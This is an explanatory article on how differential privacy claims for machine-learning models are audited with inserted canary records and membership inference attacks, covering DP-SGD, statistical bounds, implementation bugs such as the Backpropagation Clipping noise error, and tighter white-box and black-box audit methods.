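# Auditing differential privacy claims with canaries and membership inference, and whether the method can check AI safety claims

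## What does a differential privacy claim say, and what does it mean to audit one?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record in the data. Developers of machine-learning models use it to promise that anyone who inspects the finished model will learn little about whether a given record was in the training data, and so little about what that record contained. The promise comes with two numbers, ε and δ, and a proof. A privacy audit tests this promise by experiment. Auditors put records they choose into the training data, attack the trained model, and count how often they can tell which records went in.

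### Why a trained model gives away its training data

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits the training records. In the process, the model learns general patterns and also some details of individual records. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a language model of about 600,000 parameters on the text, far too few to store all the news word for word. When they typed the sentence's opening words and the first few digits, the model produced the rest of the number. They also extracted credit card numbers from another model they had trained on emails from the company Enron.

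Extracting a whole number is a severe leak. Researchers mostly study a much milder one, the membership inference attack, which uses a trained model to guess whether a given record was in its training data. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was present cannot reconstruct it either, so a defence against the weak attack also covers the strong ones. Revealing membership can also do harm by itself. If a hospital trains a dosage model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data learns that the person has the disease.

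*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) coined the term "membership inference". The attack relies on models often behaving differently on records from their training data. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models on data they controlled, recorded how the outputs differed between records inside and outside the training set, and trained a classifier to detect the same difference in the target model's outputs. Against models built from 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's.

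Large language models are harder targets because developers typically train them on an enormous dataset and pass over it about once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks at scale. Under ordinary training conditions, the attack never scored as high as 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the attacker even better conditions. They re-ran a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and randomly chose which document to include from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data apart from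 these documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the attack caught only 3.8% of those included once. Repetition made detection much easier, and the attack started to catch most scientific papers somewhere between four and eight exposures.

So a typical document leaves a faint trace. That is little reassurance to someone whose record is unusual, like the social security number in the financial news, so a useful guarantee must cover every record, including the most unusual.

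### The definition

Training is partly random (the starting weights, the choice of batches, any added noise), so one dataset can lead to many possible models, some likelier than others. Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

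Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can be anything an attacker might look for, such as "all models that complete this phone number". Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of that outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, want δ to be below one divided by the number of records. If δ equalled that value, the formula would allow an algorithm to publish one randomly chosen record in full.

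For most people, ε is easier to understand as guessing odds. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to include a record in the training data, and an attacker who knows the rest of the dataset inspects the model and guesses whether the record was included. Leaving δ aside, no model is more than e^ε times as likely under one outcome of the coin flip as under the other, so inspecting the model can move the attacker's odds from even to at most e^ε to 1. The attacker's chance of being right is therefore at most e^ε/(1+e^ε), which is 50% at ε = 0, about 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4.

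These upper limits apply to any attacker, regardless of computing power or side information, and they are rather high. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) remarked that values like ε = 2 were not uncommon and found the resulting guarantee less than satisfying. They put the guessing accuracy at 86%, slightly below what the formula gives.

Differential privacy does not prevent a model from revealing facts about people in general. If a model correctly learns that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, it reveals something about everyone with the trait, whether or not their records were in the data. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this.

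The strength of a privacy claim also depends on what counts as a record. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A record in that claim is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not a document or a person. Google's sampling could also draw the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records. By a standard result called group privacy, the bound for k records together is k times ε. For a passage with seven copies in the data, the bound is 14, which permits practically perfect guessing about whether the passage was in the training data.

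### How DP-SGD earns the guarantee

In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of records, works out for each one the gradient (the direction in which to nudge the weights so as to fit that record better), averages the gradients and nudges. DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, adds two operations to this loop. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, including each record independently with a small probability q.
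2. Compute each record's gradient separately and clip it: if it is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Update the weights with the noisy result, and start again.

Clipping makes a proof possible by limiting how far one record can shift the sum of gradients to at most C. Without that limit, an unusual record could produce a gradient of any size, so no fixed amount of noise could be sure to hide it. The noise is also on the scale of C, so an observer of the noisy sum gets only weak evidence about whether the record was there. Most batches omit the record, which weakens the evidence further. A calculation called privacy accounting then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give the claimed ε.

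This total is an upper bound because the argument makes worst-case assumptions throughout. It covers the worst possible record in the worst possible dataset. It also assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every training step, although developers usually release only the final model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) says this last assumption is made mainly because theorists have only limited ways of proving bounds without it.

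The accounting can also overstate ε. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier general method gave ε ≈ 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' method gave ε ≈ 1.26. This lowered the upper bound on the attacker's accuracy from 99.99% to 78% without any change to the algorithm. A claimed ε therefore depends on both the training and the mathematical methods available to analyze it.

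Differential privacy reduces memorisation, but it also makes models less accurate. Google tested VaultGemma with about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorised text, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some. But VaultGemma scored 11 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, against 40 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma gave a larger share of inaccurate facts than all the non-private Gemma models in the comparison. On science articles from after 2020, it did no better than GPT-2 XL, whose training data is older than the articles. These losses give developers a strong reason to accept a large ε, or to look for ways to reduce the losses elsewhere in the training pipeline.

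### Why a correct proof may protect nothing

The proof applies to an algorithm on paper, but the company runs code that may implement it incorrectly. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) examines three typical mistakes: adding biased noise, adding noise on too small a scale, and clipping gradients after averaging them. Clipping after averaging limits the size of the batch's average gradient but not each record's share of it, so one record with a huge gradient can dominate the step and the guarantee no longer holds. Such errors are not limited to amateurs' code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) found 13 privacy violations in a review of 12 open-source libraries.

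Sampling is a subtler problem. The proof needs step 1 exactly as it stands above, with an independent draw for each record. That produces batches of varying size, which modern hardware handles badly, so most implementations shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal pieces. Abadi and colleagues said openly in 2016 that they did this in practice and assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Others followed them for years, on the understanding that the difference was negligible. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that it is not. In one setting the usual analysis gives an ε below 1.96, while the true worst-case value for shuffled batches is above 10.99. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, then attacked models trained with shuffling and measured leakage of up to four times the theoretical figure.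 (Google avoided this trap with VaultGemma by sampling at random and using an analysis to match.)

Sometimes the algorithm itself is flawed. The sparse vector technique is a classic tool for answering many questions about a dataset privately, but manual analyses cited in the 2025 survey by Annamalai and colleagues found that most implementations of it are not differentially private at all.

### Canaries, and what an audit is for

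All of this is a reason to attack the real system, but a successful attack can be hard to interpret. A model may reproduce a passage from its training data because it memorised the passage, or merely because the passage is easy to predict. An earlier team had searched for prompts that would make a model recite a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and had taken success as a sign of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used the same search to make Llama 2 13B recite a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, made long after that model's training ended. Reciting a passage is therefore weak evidence of memorisation without a comparison against text that was certainly absent from the training data.

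Auditors make the comparison with canaries, which are records they insert or withhold at random so that they know which ones were in the training data. One canary used by Carlini and colleagues was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". They had drawn the digits at random, so only training could make a model assign them a higher probability than other digits. The trained model gave that number a higher probability than any alternative. They designed the test for ordinary models with no formal privacy claim, and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's text-completion system for email.

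To audit a DP claim, auditors flip a coin to decide whether to include a canary in the training data, train the model, attack it to guess the result of the flip, and repeat this often enough to rule out luck. A high success rate limits how small ε can be. At ε = 2, an attacker can be right at most 88% of the time, so one who is reliably right 90% of the time shows that ε is above 2. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) write in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that the proof gives an upper bound on the privacy parameters and the audit gives a lower bound. The true privacy loss should lie in between.

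An audit contradicts a claim when its lower bound on ε is higher than the claimed upper bound, which means at least one of the bounds is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found such a contradiction when they audited Backpropagation Clipping, a method whose developers reported ε = 0.21 on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their canary was one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without, and concluded that ε was above 2.79. The error came from a mistaken division by the batch size, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

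When the audit's lower bound is below the proof's upper bound, the gap between them limits how loose the proof can be. Jagielski and colleagues found a lower bound within a factor of about ten of the proved ε for DP-SGD. Earlier refinements of the proof had lowered that ε by a factor of more than a thousand, and the new result meant that theorists could not expect another improvement that large. Jagielski and colleagues compared their work to cryptanalysis, where people attack ciphers to learn how far to trust them. They did not think attacks alone could ever settle how private an algorithm is, because nobody can anticipate every future attack.

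*Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that auditors can run the same attacks on a model that has no formal guarantee. They can still measure leakage, but they have no claimed ε to compare it with. Most claims developers make about their models also lack a formal guarantee, including safety claims, which state that a trained model has a property such as rarely causing harm or having no hidden objective. In the VaultGemma report, a few paragraphs before the ε, Google says it filtered the training data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The filtering may well have done so, but the statement comes with no figure for how often the model still produces such utterances and no proof that the rate stays under any limit. Can auditors test a statement like that the way they test an ε, by planting something known and measuring how well they find it?

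## How does a canary test produce a number that can contradict the claim?

A canary test gives the auditor two rates. The true positive rate is how often the attack labels the canary a member when it was in the training data, and the false positive rate is how often the attack does so when it wasn't. Differential privacy limits how far the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate, so an auditor who finds a wider gap than the claimed ε allows has refuted the claim.

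### From the definition to the two rates

Let D be a dataset without the canary and D′ the same dataset with the canary added. Any attack, however complicated, is a rule that takes a trained model and answers "member" or "non-member". Put every model that gets the answer "member" into a set S. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the probability that training on D′ produces a model in S, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training on D does. The definition of differential privacy holds for every set of outcomes, including this one, so

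TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If the attack uses random numbers of its own, the inequality holds for each way they can come out, and therefore on average.

An auditor reads the inequality in the other direction. The attack's rates are known, at least roughly, and ε is in doubt:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack flags 60% of the models trained with the canary and 10% of those trained without it, then, ignoring δ, ε is at least ln(60/10), or about 1.79. This contradicts a developer's claim that ε = 1.

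The definition also applies to "non-member" answers, which gives another bound: ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)). This bound is sometimes larger. In an example from Jagielski and colleagues, the attack answers "member" for 80% of one group and 40% of the other. The "member" answers give a bound of ln 2, about 0.69, while the "non-member" answers give ln 3, about 1.10. Taking the larger bound requires no extra training, and recent audits such as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) routinely do so.

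In principle, auditors lose nothing by looking only at error rates. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved the converse, that an algorithm is differentially private if the limits on false alarms and missed detections hold for every possible test and every pair of neighbouring datasets. Any violation therefore means that some attack on some pair of datasets breaks those limits, and the auditor has to find that attack.

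### Counting hits and false alarms

Auditors don't know the two rates exactly, so they estimate them by training many models. Putting the observed rates directly into the formula can give a badly wrong estimate of ε. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme case of an attack with one hit in N models and no false alarms. The observed false positive rate is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the formula gives ε = ∞. After one more model on each side, the auditor might have one hit and one false alarm, which is no evidence of a leak.

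The procedure that Jagielski and colleagues introduced for DP-SGD in 2020 deals with this by using pessimistic estimates of both rates. In outline:

1. Choose the canary and the attack, including the threshold at which the attack answers "member".
2. Train N models with the canary and N without, using fresh randomness each time.
3. Count the hits and the false alarms.
4. Replace the observed true positive rate with a lower confidence limit and the observed false positive rate with an upper one. For 99% confidence overall, allow each limit a 0.5% chance of being wrong.
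5. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two limits. If the datasets differ in k records, divide by k, because group privacy lets the leak grow with k.

The limits in step 4 are Clopper-Pearson limits, named after the two statisticians who published them in 1934. For the false alarms, the upper limit is the highest true rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur 0.5% of the time. Separate training runs are independent trials, so the auditor can compute this limit exactly from the binomial distribution. The limits are conservative. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that they contain the true rate at least as often as the confidence level requires, and typically more often, so the resulting ε tends to be lower than the data would justify.

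The procedure works because both limits hold with 99% probability, and when they do, the true ratio of the rates is at least the ratio of the limits. Differential privacy caps the true ratio at e^ε (for one record, with δ = 0), so in that case ε is at least the logarithm in step 5.

### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Even a perfect attack, with 500 hits in 500 models and no false alarms in the other 500, does not show that ε is infinite. If the attack's actual false positive rate were p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 500 models would be (1 − p)^500, which is 0.5% when p is about 0.0105. The upper limit on the false positive rate is therefore about 1.05%, and by symmetry the lower limit on the hit rate is about 98.95%. Dividing the second limit by the first gives about 94, and the natural logarithm of 94 is 4.54, which is the highest ε that an audit with 500 models a side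 can show at 99% confidence.

Jagielski and colleagues reached this ceiling when they turned off the noise and started every model from the same weights. Their attack made no mistakes, and the audit returned an ε of 4.54, although the proof gives no finite ε for training without noise. A result at the ceiling depends on how many models the auditors trained, so it reveals very little about the algorithm.

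Training more models raises the ceiling slowly. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.3, so the ceiling is 6.85 with 5,000 models a side and 9.15 with 50,000. With ten models a side, it is only 0.36, even if the attack is flawless.

To contradict VaultGemma's claim of ε ≤ 2 with 99% confidence using this procedure, an auditor would have to train at least 42 models with the canary and 42 without it, each with a billion parameters, even if the attack were never wrong. Real attacks are often wrong, and in their survey, Annamalai and colleagues put the usual requirement at thousands of observations, if not millions. Researchers have therefore worked on audits that need only one training run.

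### A claim of 0.21 and a measurement of 2.79

The procedure is practical for small models, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to refute the claim made for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they reported 98.7% accuracy at ε = 0.07, while the best DP-SGD model they knew of had reached 98.1% at ε = 2.93. Tramèr and colleagues ran the released code with the settings that gave the most accurate MNIST model. It produced models with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

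Tramèr and colleagues treated the code as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a model. Adding their canary, the mislabelled digit with the checkerboard, brought the dataset to 60,001 images. Their simple attack computed the model's loss on the canary, a measure of how badly the model fits the canary's label. It output "member" if the loss was below 2.64, which means the model gave the false label a probability above roughly 7%.

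The attack was run on 100,000 models trained on the canary and 100,000 trained without it. It correctly flagged 4,922 of the first group and wrongly flagged 174 of the second. The claim limits the hit rate to about e^0.21, or 1.23, times the false positive rate, which here allows about 216 hits in 100,000. The attack's hit rate was more than twenty times that limit, which contradicts the claim.

Tramèr and colleagues then asked for an extreme level of confidence, allowing a chance of error below one in ten billion. At that level, the Clopper-Pearson limits are 4,491 hits at least and 274 false alarms at most, out of 100,000 each. The calculation is

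ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln(16.4) ≈ 2.79

The raw counts would have given an ε of 3.34, so requiring such high confidence lowered the result by about half a unit. The true ε was therefore more than thirteen times the claimed value, and at least close to the older method's 2.93.

The attack looks weak by ordinary standards. It missed 95% of the models that had trained on the canary. If a coin flip had decided whether each model trained on the canary, the attack would have been right 52.4% of the time. An ε of 0.21 permits an accuracy of up to 55.2%, so an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy at this threshold would have found nothing wrong. All the evidence came from the rare cases where the attack answered "member", because those answers were right 28 times as often as they were wrong. An audit can therefore succeed with an attack that rarely answers "member", provided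 those answers are seldom wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues trained 200,000 models, far more than they needed to refute the claim, because they wanted a high lower bound and, as they admit, a nicer-looking figure. They say that 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence. A rough calculation supports this. With 500 models on each side, the same attack would typically score about 25 hits and one false alarm, which gives an audited ε above 0.6. That is much less than 2.79 but still about three times the claim. The number of models an auditor needs therefore depends on how wrong the claim is. A large error can be exposed with relatively few, but showing that a claim of 2.7 should have been 2.8 would take an enormous number.

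### A division by 4,096

Backpropagation Clipping limits each record's influence by clipping the input to each network layer to a length C₁ and the error signal that travels back through the layer to a length C₂. The layer's gradient is computed from these two quantities, so one record can contribute at most C₁ · C₂ to it. The audited settings were C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, so the limit was 0.01. Stevens and colleagues give the same figure. The noise should be proportional to this limit.

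The code scaled its noise to a limit 4,096 times smaller. Like most training code, it averaged the loss over the batch, so each record's gradient had already been divided by the batch size, 4,096, before it was clipped. The programmers reasoned that if every record's gradient is at most 0.01 and the code averages 4,096 of them, one record can move the average by at most 0.01/4,096. That would be correct if clipping came before the division. Because clipping came afterwards, a single record could still move the batch gradient by the full 0.01, while the noise was on the scale of about 0.0000024.

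Stevens and colleagues had attributed their low ε to aggressive clipping, which reduces the noise required. This was plausible, and the proof on paper gave no reason to doubt it. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other implementations with very similar mistakes. They suggest a sanity check that doesn't require training thousands of models. If one record can move the batch gradient by at most s, then a batch of 4,096 records cannot produce a gradient longer than 4,096 times s. The code failed this check. With the correct limit it passed, but the additional noise made the models much less accurate.

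The check takes far less work than the audit, but someone has to think of it first, and it finds only this kind of bug. The audit required no theory of what might be wrong. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their proof. Tramèr and colleagues credited them for publishing code that faithfully reproduced every aspect of the paper, which made the analysis much easier.

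### Why auditors throw models away

The canary and the threshold of 2.64 both came from earlier experiments. To choose the canary, Tramèr and colleagues tested each of the first 25 images in the MNIST test set, training 1,000 models with each image and another 1,000 on the original data alone. They kept the image with the highest audited ε and added the checkerboard. To choose the threshold, they trained 2,000 more models, half with the canary and half without, and picked the loss value with the best ratio of hits to false alarms. They then discarded all 28,000 models and trained new ones for the audit.

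A confidence limit is valid only if the auditor fixed the test before seeing the data used to compute it. Any threshold can look better than it is by chance, because a few false alarms happened to fall on the right side of it. An auditor who tries every threshold and reports the best result is partly selecting for that luck. The same is true of trying 25 images and reporting the highest score. Testing the chosen threshold and image on fresh models removes this bias, while real differences remain.

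*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this shortcut produces a false bound. The paper simulated a simple private algorithm with a known privacy loss and audited it 10,000 times in each of several settings. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of the audits should report a lower bound above the true value, but up to 19.4% did when the auditor chose the threshold on the same data used to compute the bound. In the worst setting, the share rose with more data, from 1.8% with 100 samples a side to 19.4% with 10,000.

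Five of the six well-known audits that Dorseuil and colleagues re-analysed had used this shortcut, though three of the five papers acknowledge the problem. The sixth, by Jagielski and colleagues, avoided it by training a separate batch of 500 models a side to find the threshold. Valid methods lowered the audited ε in the other five by between 5% and 93%. For example, when Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced the method from the 2023 paper *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, it gave 3.11 against a claimed ε of 4, and 1.84 after correction. A result of 3.11 suggests that the proof is nearly exact, but with 1.84 the true ε could be much smaller than claimed. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that some of the drop is due to the valid methods being overcautious, so 1.84 probably understates the audit's result.

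Nobody noticed the inflation for years because most audited values were so far below the claimed ε that even inflated ones did not contradict it. As audits get closer to the claimed ε, inflation can make correct code appear to violate its claim. If an audited ε is too low, the auditor has only learned less than they could have.

An auditor can avoid discarding models by fixing a list of thresholds in advance and dividing the permitted error among them, so that all the limits hold at once. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) combines the two approaches, using separate calibration runs to set the thresholds and then dividing the error among them. *Canaries in the Bank* has to divide its 5% error among five canaries with four limits each, or 0.25% per limit if the shares are equal. Dorseuil and colleagues also tried splitting the data into five parts, choosing the threshold on one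 part, computing the bound on the other four, and rotating. On Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, this raised the audited ε by 16% to 40% with no additional training.

Jagielski and colleagues ran their attack with one, two, four and eight poisoned records, each at 99% confidence, and reported the highest ε. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that reporting the best of several valid bounds is again a selection. The four 1% chances of error can add up to 4%, so strictly speaking the reported numbers hold with 96% confidence. The difference matters little when the audited ε is a tenth of the claimed one. It would also have mattered little for Backpropagation Clipping, because Tramèr and colleagues' tests each had a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. They could have tried a million combinations of canary and threshold and still kept the chance of a false accusation no higher than one in ten thousand.

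### What the stated confidence covers

Jagielski and colleagues stress that their 99% confidence level accounts only for the randomness that comes from training a finite number of models. If someone repeated the audit many times, at most one audit in a hundred would report a lower bound above the true ε. This confidence level doesn't depend on any assumption about how neural networks behave, and the auditor can bring it as close to 100% as they like by training more models.

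Ordinary Clopper-Pearson limits assume that the runs are independent. Canaries in a single model share a training run, so their scores are correlated and these limits do not apply. One-run audits therefore need different mathematics.

The auditor must also test the same guarantee that the developer claimed. Tramèr and colleagues added a record, while Jagielski and colleagues replaced records. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so an algorithm that satisfies ε = 1 for additions and removals may leak up to ε = 2 for replacements. An auditor who replaces records and measures 1.5 therefore has not refuted a claim of ε = 1 for additions and removals. Annamalai and colleagues complain that several important papers do not make clear which version they audit. The allowance δ can cause a similar mismatch. The basic procedure sets δ to zero, but Jagielski and colleagues note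 that an algorithm that fails at some ε with δ = 0 might still satisfy half that ε with a very small δ. They give a corrected formula for claims that include a δ.

The confidence is also one-sided, because an audit gives only a lower bound on ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) expresses the true ε as the largest value that any pair of neighbouring datasets and any test could produce, but an audit tries only one pair and one test, or a handful. Jagielski and colleagues audited an algorithm with a proved ε of 4 on shopping records. A standard membership inference attack gave an audited ε of 0.04, while their own attack, which used specially designed records, gave 0.46. Training more models would have made the 0.04 more precise but would not have brought it closer to 0.46.

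## How strong must the canary be, and how much must the auditor see?

An audited ε depends on the canary and the attack as well as on the model. The figures of 0.04 and 0.46 came from different tests of the same algorithm on the same shopping records. Jagielski and colleagues found a larger difference when they trained small networks without noise on pictures of T-shirts and trousers. The audit reached its ceiling of 4.54 only when every model started from the same weights. With ordinary random starting weights, the same attack returned between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on the clipping limit.

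Some of that drop may be real protection, since random starting weights also make the canary's effect harder to see. But the proof for DP-SGD doesn't count this randomness as protection. It holds for any fixed starting weights, so an auditor can fix them. An auditor who doesn't may get 0.10 even for an algorithm with no privacy guarantee.

### What the auditor may choose and see

The proof covers an attacker who chooses every other record, sees the weights after every step, and knows everything except the random noise and which batches contained the canary. An audit can use all or only some of these powers. Annamalai and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can insert and which models the auditor can see.

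The most powerful auditor chooses the whole dataset, including datasets that would never produce a useful model. A weaker one leaves the dataset alone but inserts a gradient they choose at each training step. The weakest adds one ordinary record before training starts. Any of them may see every intermediate model (white-box access) or only the final one. Seeing only the final model is usually called black-box access in this field, since most such attacks need only that model's loss on the canary.

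Real attackers seldom have white-box access, except in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by exchanging updates. White-box audits therefore mostly help check the code and the proof, while black-box audits come closer to measuring what a real attacker could learn.

### Why clipping defeats ordinary backdoors

A canary is easier to detect when it has a large effect on the model. A backdoor attack creates such an effect with images that carry a small pattern and a false label, so that the model learns to link the two. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for a record x is x times a multiplier that grows with the model's error on x. A false label makes this multiplier large. Without clipping, doubling the multiplier halves the number of canaries the attacker needs. Clipping limits the gradient's length, so increasing the error has no further effect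 once the gradient reaches that limit.

Jagielski and colleagues tried a standard backdoor, a five-by-five-pixel white square in the corner of clothing images. The audited ε never exceeded 0.11, even when training added no noise.

Jagielski and colleagues couldn't make the canary's gradient longer, so they changed its direction. The gradients of ordinary records vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and a canary gradient of length C is easier to detect where they vary little. The best direction depends on the model's weights at each step, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. But for logistic regression, the variance of ordinary gradients in the canary's direction is at most the variance of x_p · x, where x_p is the canary and x is an ordinary record. This bound depends only on the data, and a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the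 direction of x_p that makes it smallest. They scaled a record in that direction to the size of a normal record, gave it the label the model thought least likely, and inserted up to eight copies.

This canary gave an audited ε between 2.5 and 1,500 times that of a standard membership inference attack, depending on the dataset and model. On the clothing images, its audited ε was almost four times the white square's on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the white square never gave a bound above zero. With fixed starting weights, the highest audited ε on the clothing images was 0.89 at a proved ε of 4 and 1.90 at a proved ε of 8. The proved values were still at least four times the audited ones, and the experiment couldn't show whether the attack was too weak or the proved bound too loose.

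### Trade-off curves

In 2021 Milad Nasr and colleagues got an audited ε close to the claimed one by using every power the proof allows. As *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* recounts, they chose an empty dataset, so that the model trained either on the canary alone or on nothing, and they watched every step. The proof was therefore nearly exact for this unusual case. When they used a real dataset, the audited ε fell below 1 at a claimed ε of 8, even though they could still see every step and insert gradients.

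*Tight Auditing* (Nasr et al., 2023) attributes much of this loss to the statistics. An (ε, δ) guarantee is mostly about rare outcomes, with probabilities around δ, and an auditor may need an enormous number of trials to see even one. But the auditor knows that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, so they can estimate the centre and width of the bell curve from a modest sample, then calculate how often extreme values occur without seeing one.

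The tool for this is the trade-off curve. For each false positive rate, it gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can achieve, where the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained on the canary that the attack misses. If the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, the curve is

FNR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A single number, μ, fixes the whole curve, and μ = 0 means that the attacker can only guess. Each μ corresponds to a whole family of (ε, δ) pairs, so an auditor can measure μ at any convenient error rate and convert it into an ε for the δ in the claim.

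Suppose the true ε is 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which for Gaussian noise means a μ of about 0.25. Suppose also that an attack has a false positive rate of 23% and a true positive rate of about 31%. The formula from the previous section gives ln(31/23), or 0.3, and more trials would not improve it. Yet the attack is already close to the best possible at that false positive rate. Putting the same two rates into the Gaussian curve gives a μ of about 0.25, and an ε close to 1. In the empty-dataset experiment, the older formula needed 100 million observations to get a tight result, while the Gaussian curve needed 1,000.

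### A tight audit for the cost of two runs

The other saving comes from treating every training step as a separate experiment:

1. At each step, compute the noisy sum of clipped gradients for a batch as usual.
2. Do the same for a second batch, and add a canary gradient that is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals C.
3. Take the dot product of each sum with the canary gradient. This reads off the one coordinate where the canary sits, and ordinary gradients usually have little there.
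4. Update the weights using the first sum, so that the canary never affects the model.
5. Pick a threshold, count the errors over all the steps, replace the two error rates with their upper confidence limits, and calculate μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).
6. Combine the steps into an ε for the whole run, using the same kind of accounting as the proof.

After rescaling, the readings scatter around 0 without the canary and around 1 with it, both with standard deviation σ. This is exactly the two-bell-curve problem. The work is about the same as for two training runs.

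On CIFAR-10, with a 79% accurate network and a claimed ε of 8, this gave an audited ε of 5.80 with Clopper-Pearson limits and 7.09 with a Bayesian method. The older formula gave 3.63 and 5.07. A dataset of random pixels and labels gave about the same result as the photographs, so the proof is nearly exact for ordinary data too, if the attacker sees every step. Tighter audits can also find smaller bugs. When the team deliberately added too little noise, the new method detected the error at a true ε of 1.57 and a claimed ε of 1.27, while the older methods missed a true ε of 2.17.

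These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the team chose thresholds on the same data it used to compute the bounds. The correction by Dorseuil and colleagues lowered the method's result considerably, although *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* argues that reusing the data matters little because every threshold should give roughly the same μ.

The method also makes more assumptions than the older one. If an attack does better than the claimed curve allows, the code violates its privacy claim, whatever shape the noise has. But the conversion from μ to ε is correct only if the noise has the assumed shape. When the audit combines the steps, it also assumes that batches were sampled as claimed, so it would probably miss the shuffling problem that made some published values of ε several times too small.

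### When the auditor sees only the final model

The same paper then tested weaker auditors. One inserted images instead of gradients, optimising each image against the model's current weights, and could still see every training step. Its audit stayed nearly tight for claimed ε below 10 on the larger of the two image networks but was much looser on the smaller one. When the auditor could see only the final model, training 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it gave an audited ε of about 1.6 at a claimed ε of 8. The audit detected no leakage on random data.

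Either final models leak much less than the proof allows, or the attacks on them are poor. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that the attacks could be much better. The auditor is free to choose the starting weights, so they first trained the model without privacy on other data of the same kind. When private training began, the model already fitted ordinary records well, so their gradients were small and the canary (a blank image) stood out. On MNIST, five rounds of this preparation cut the average gradient length at the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. The audited ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48 at a claimed ε of 10.

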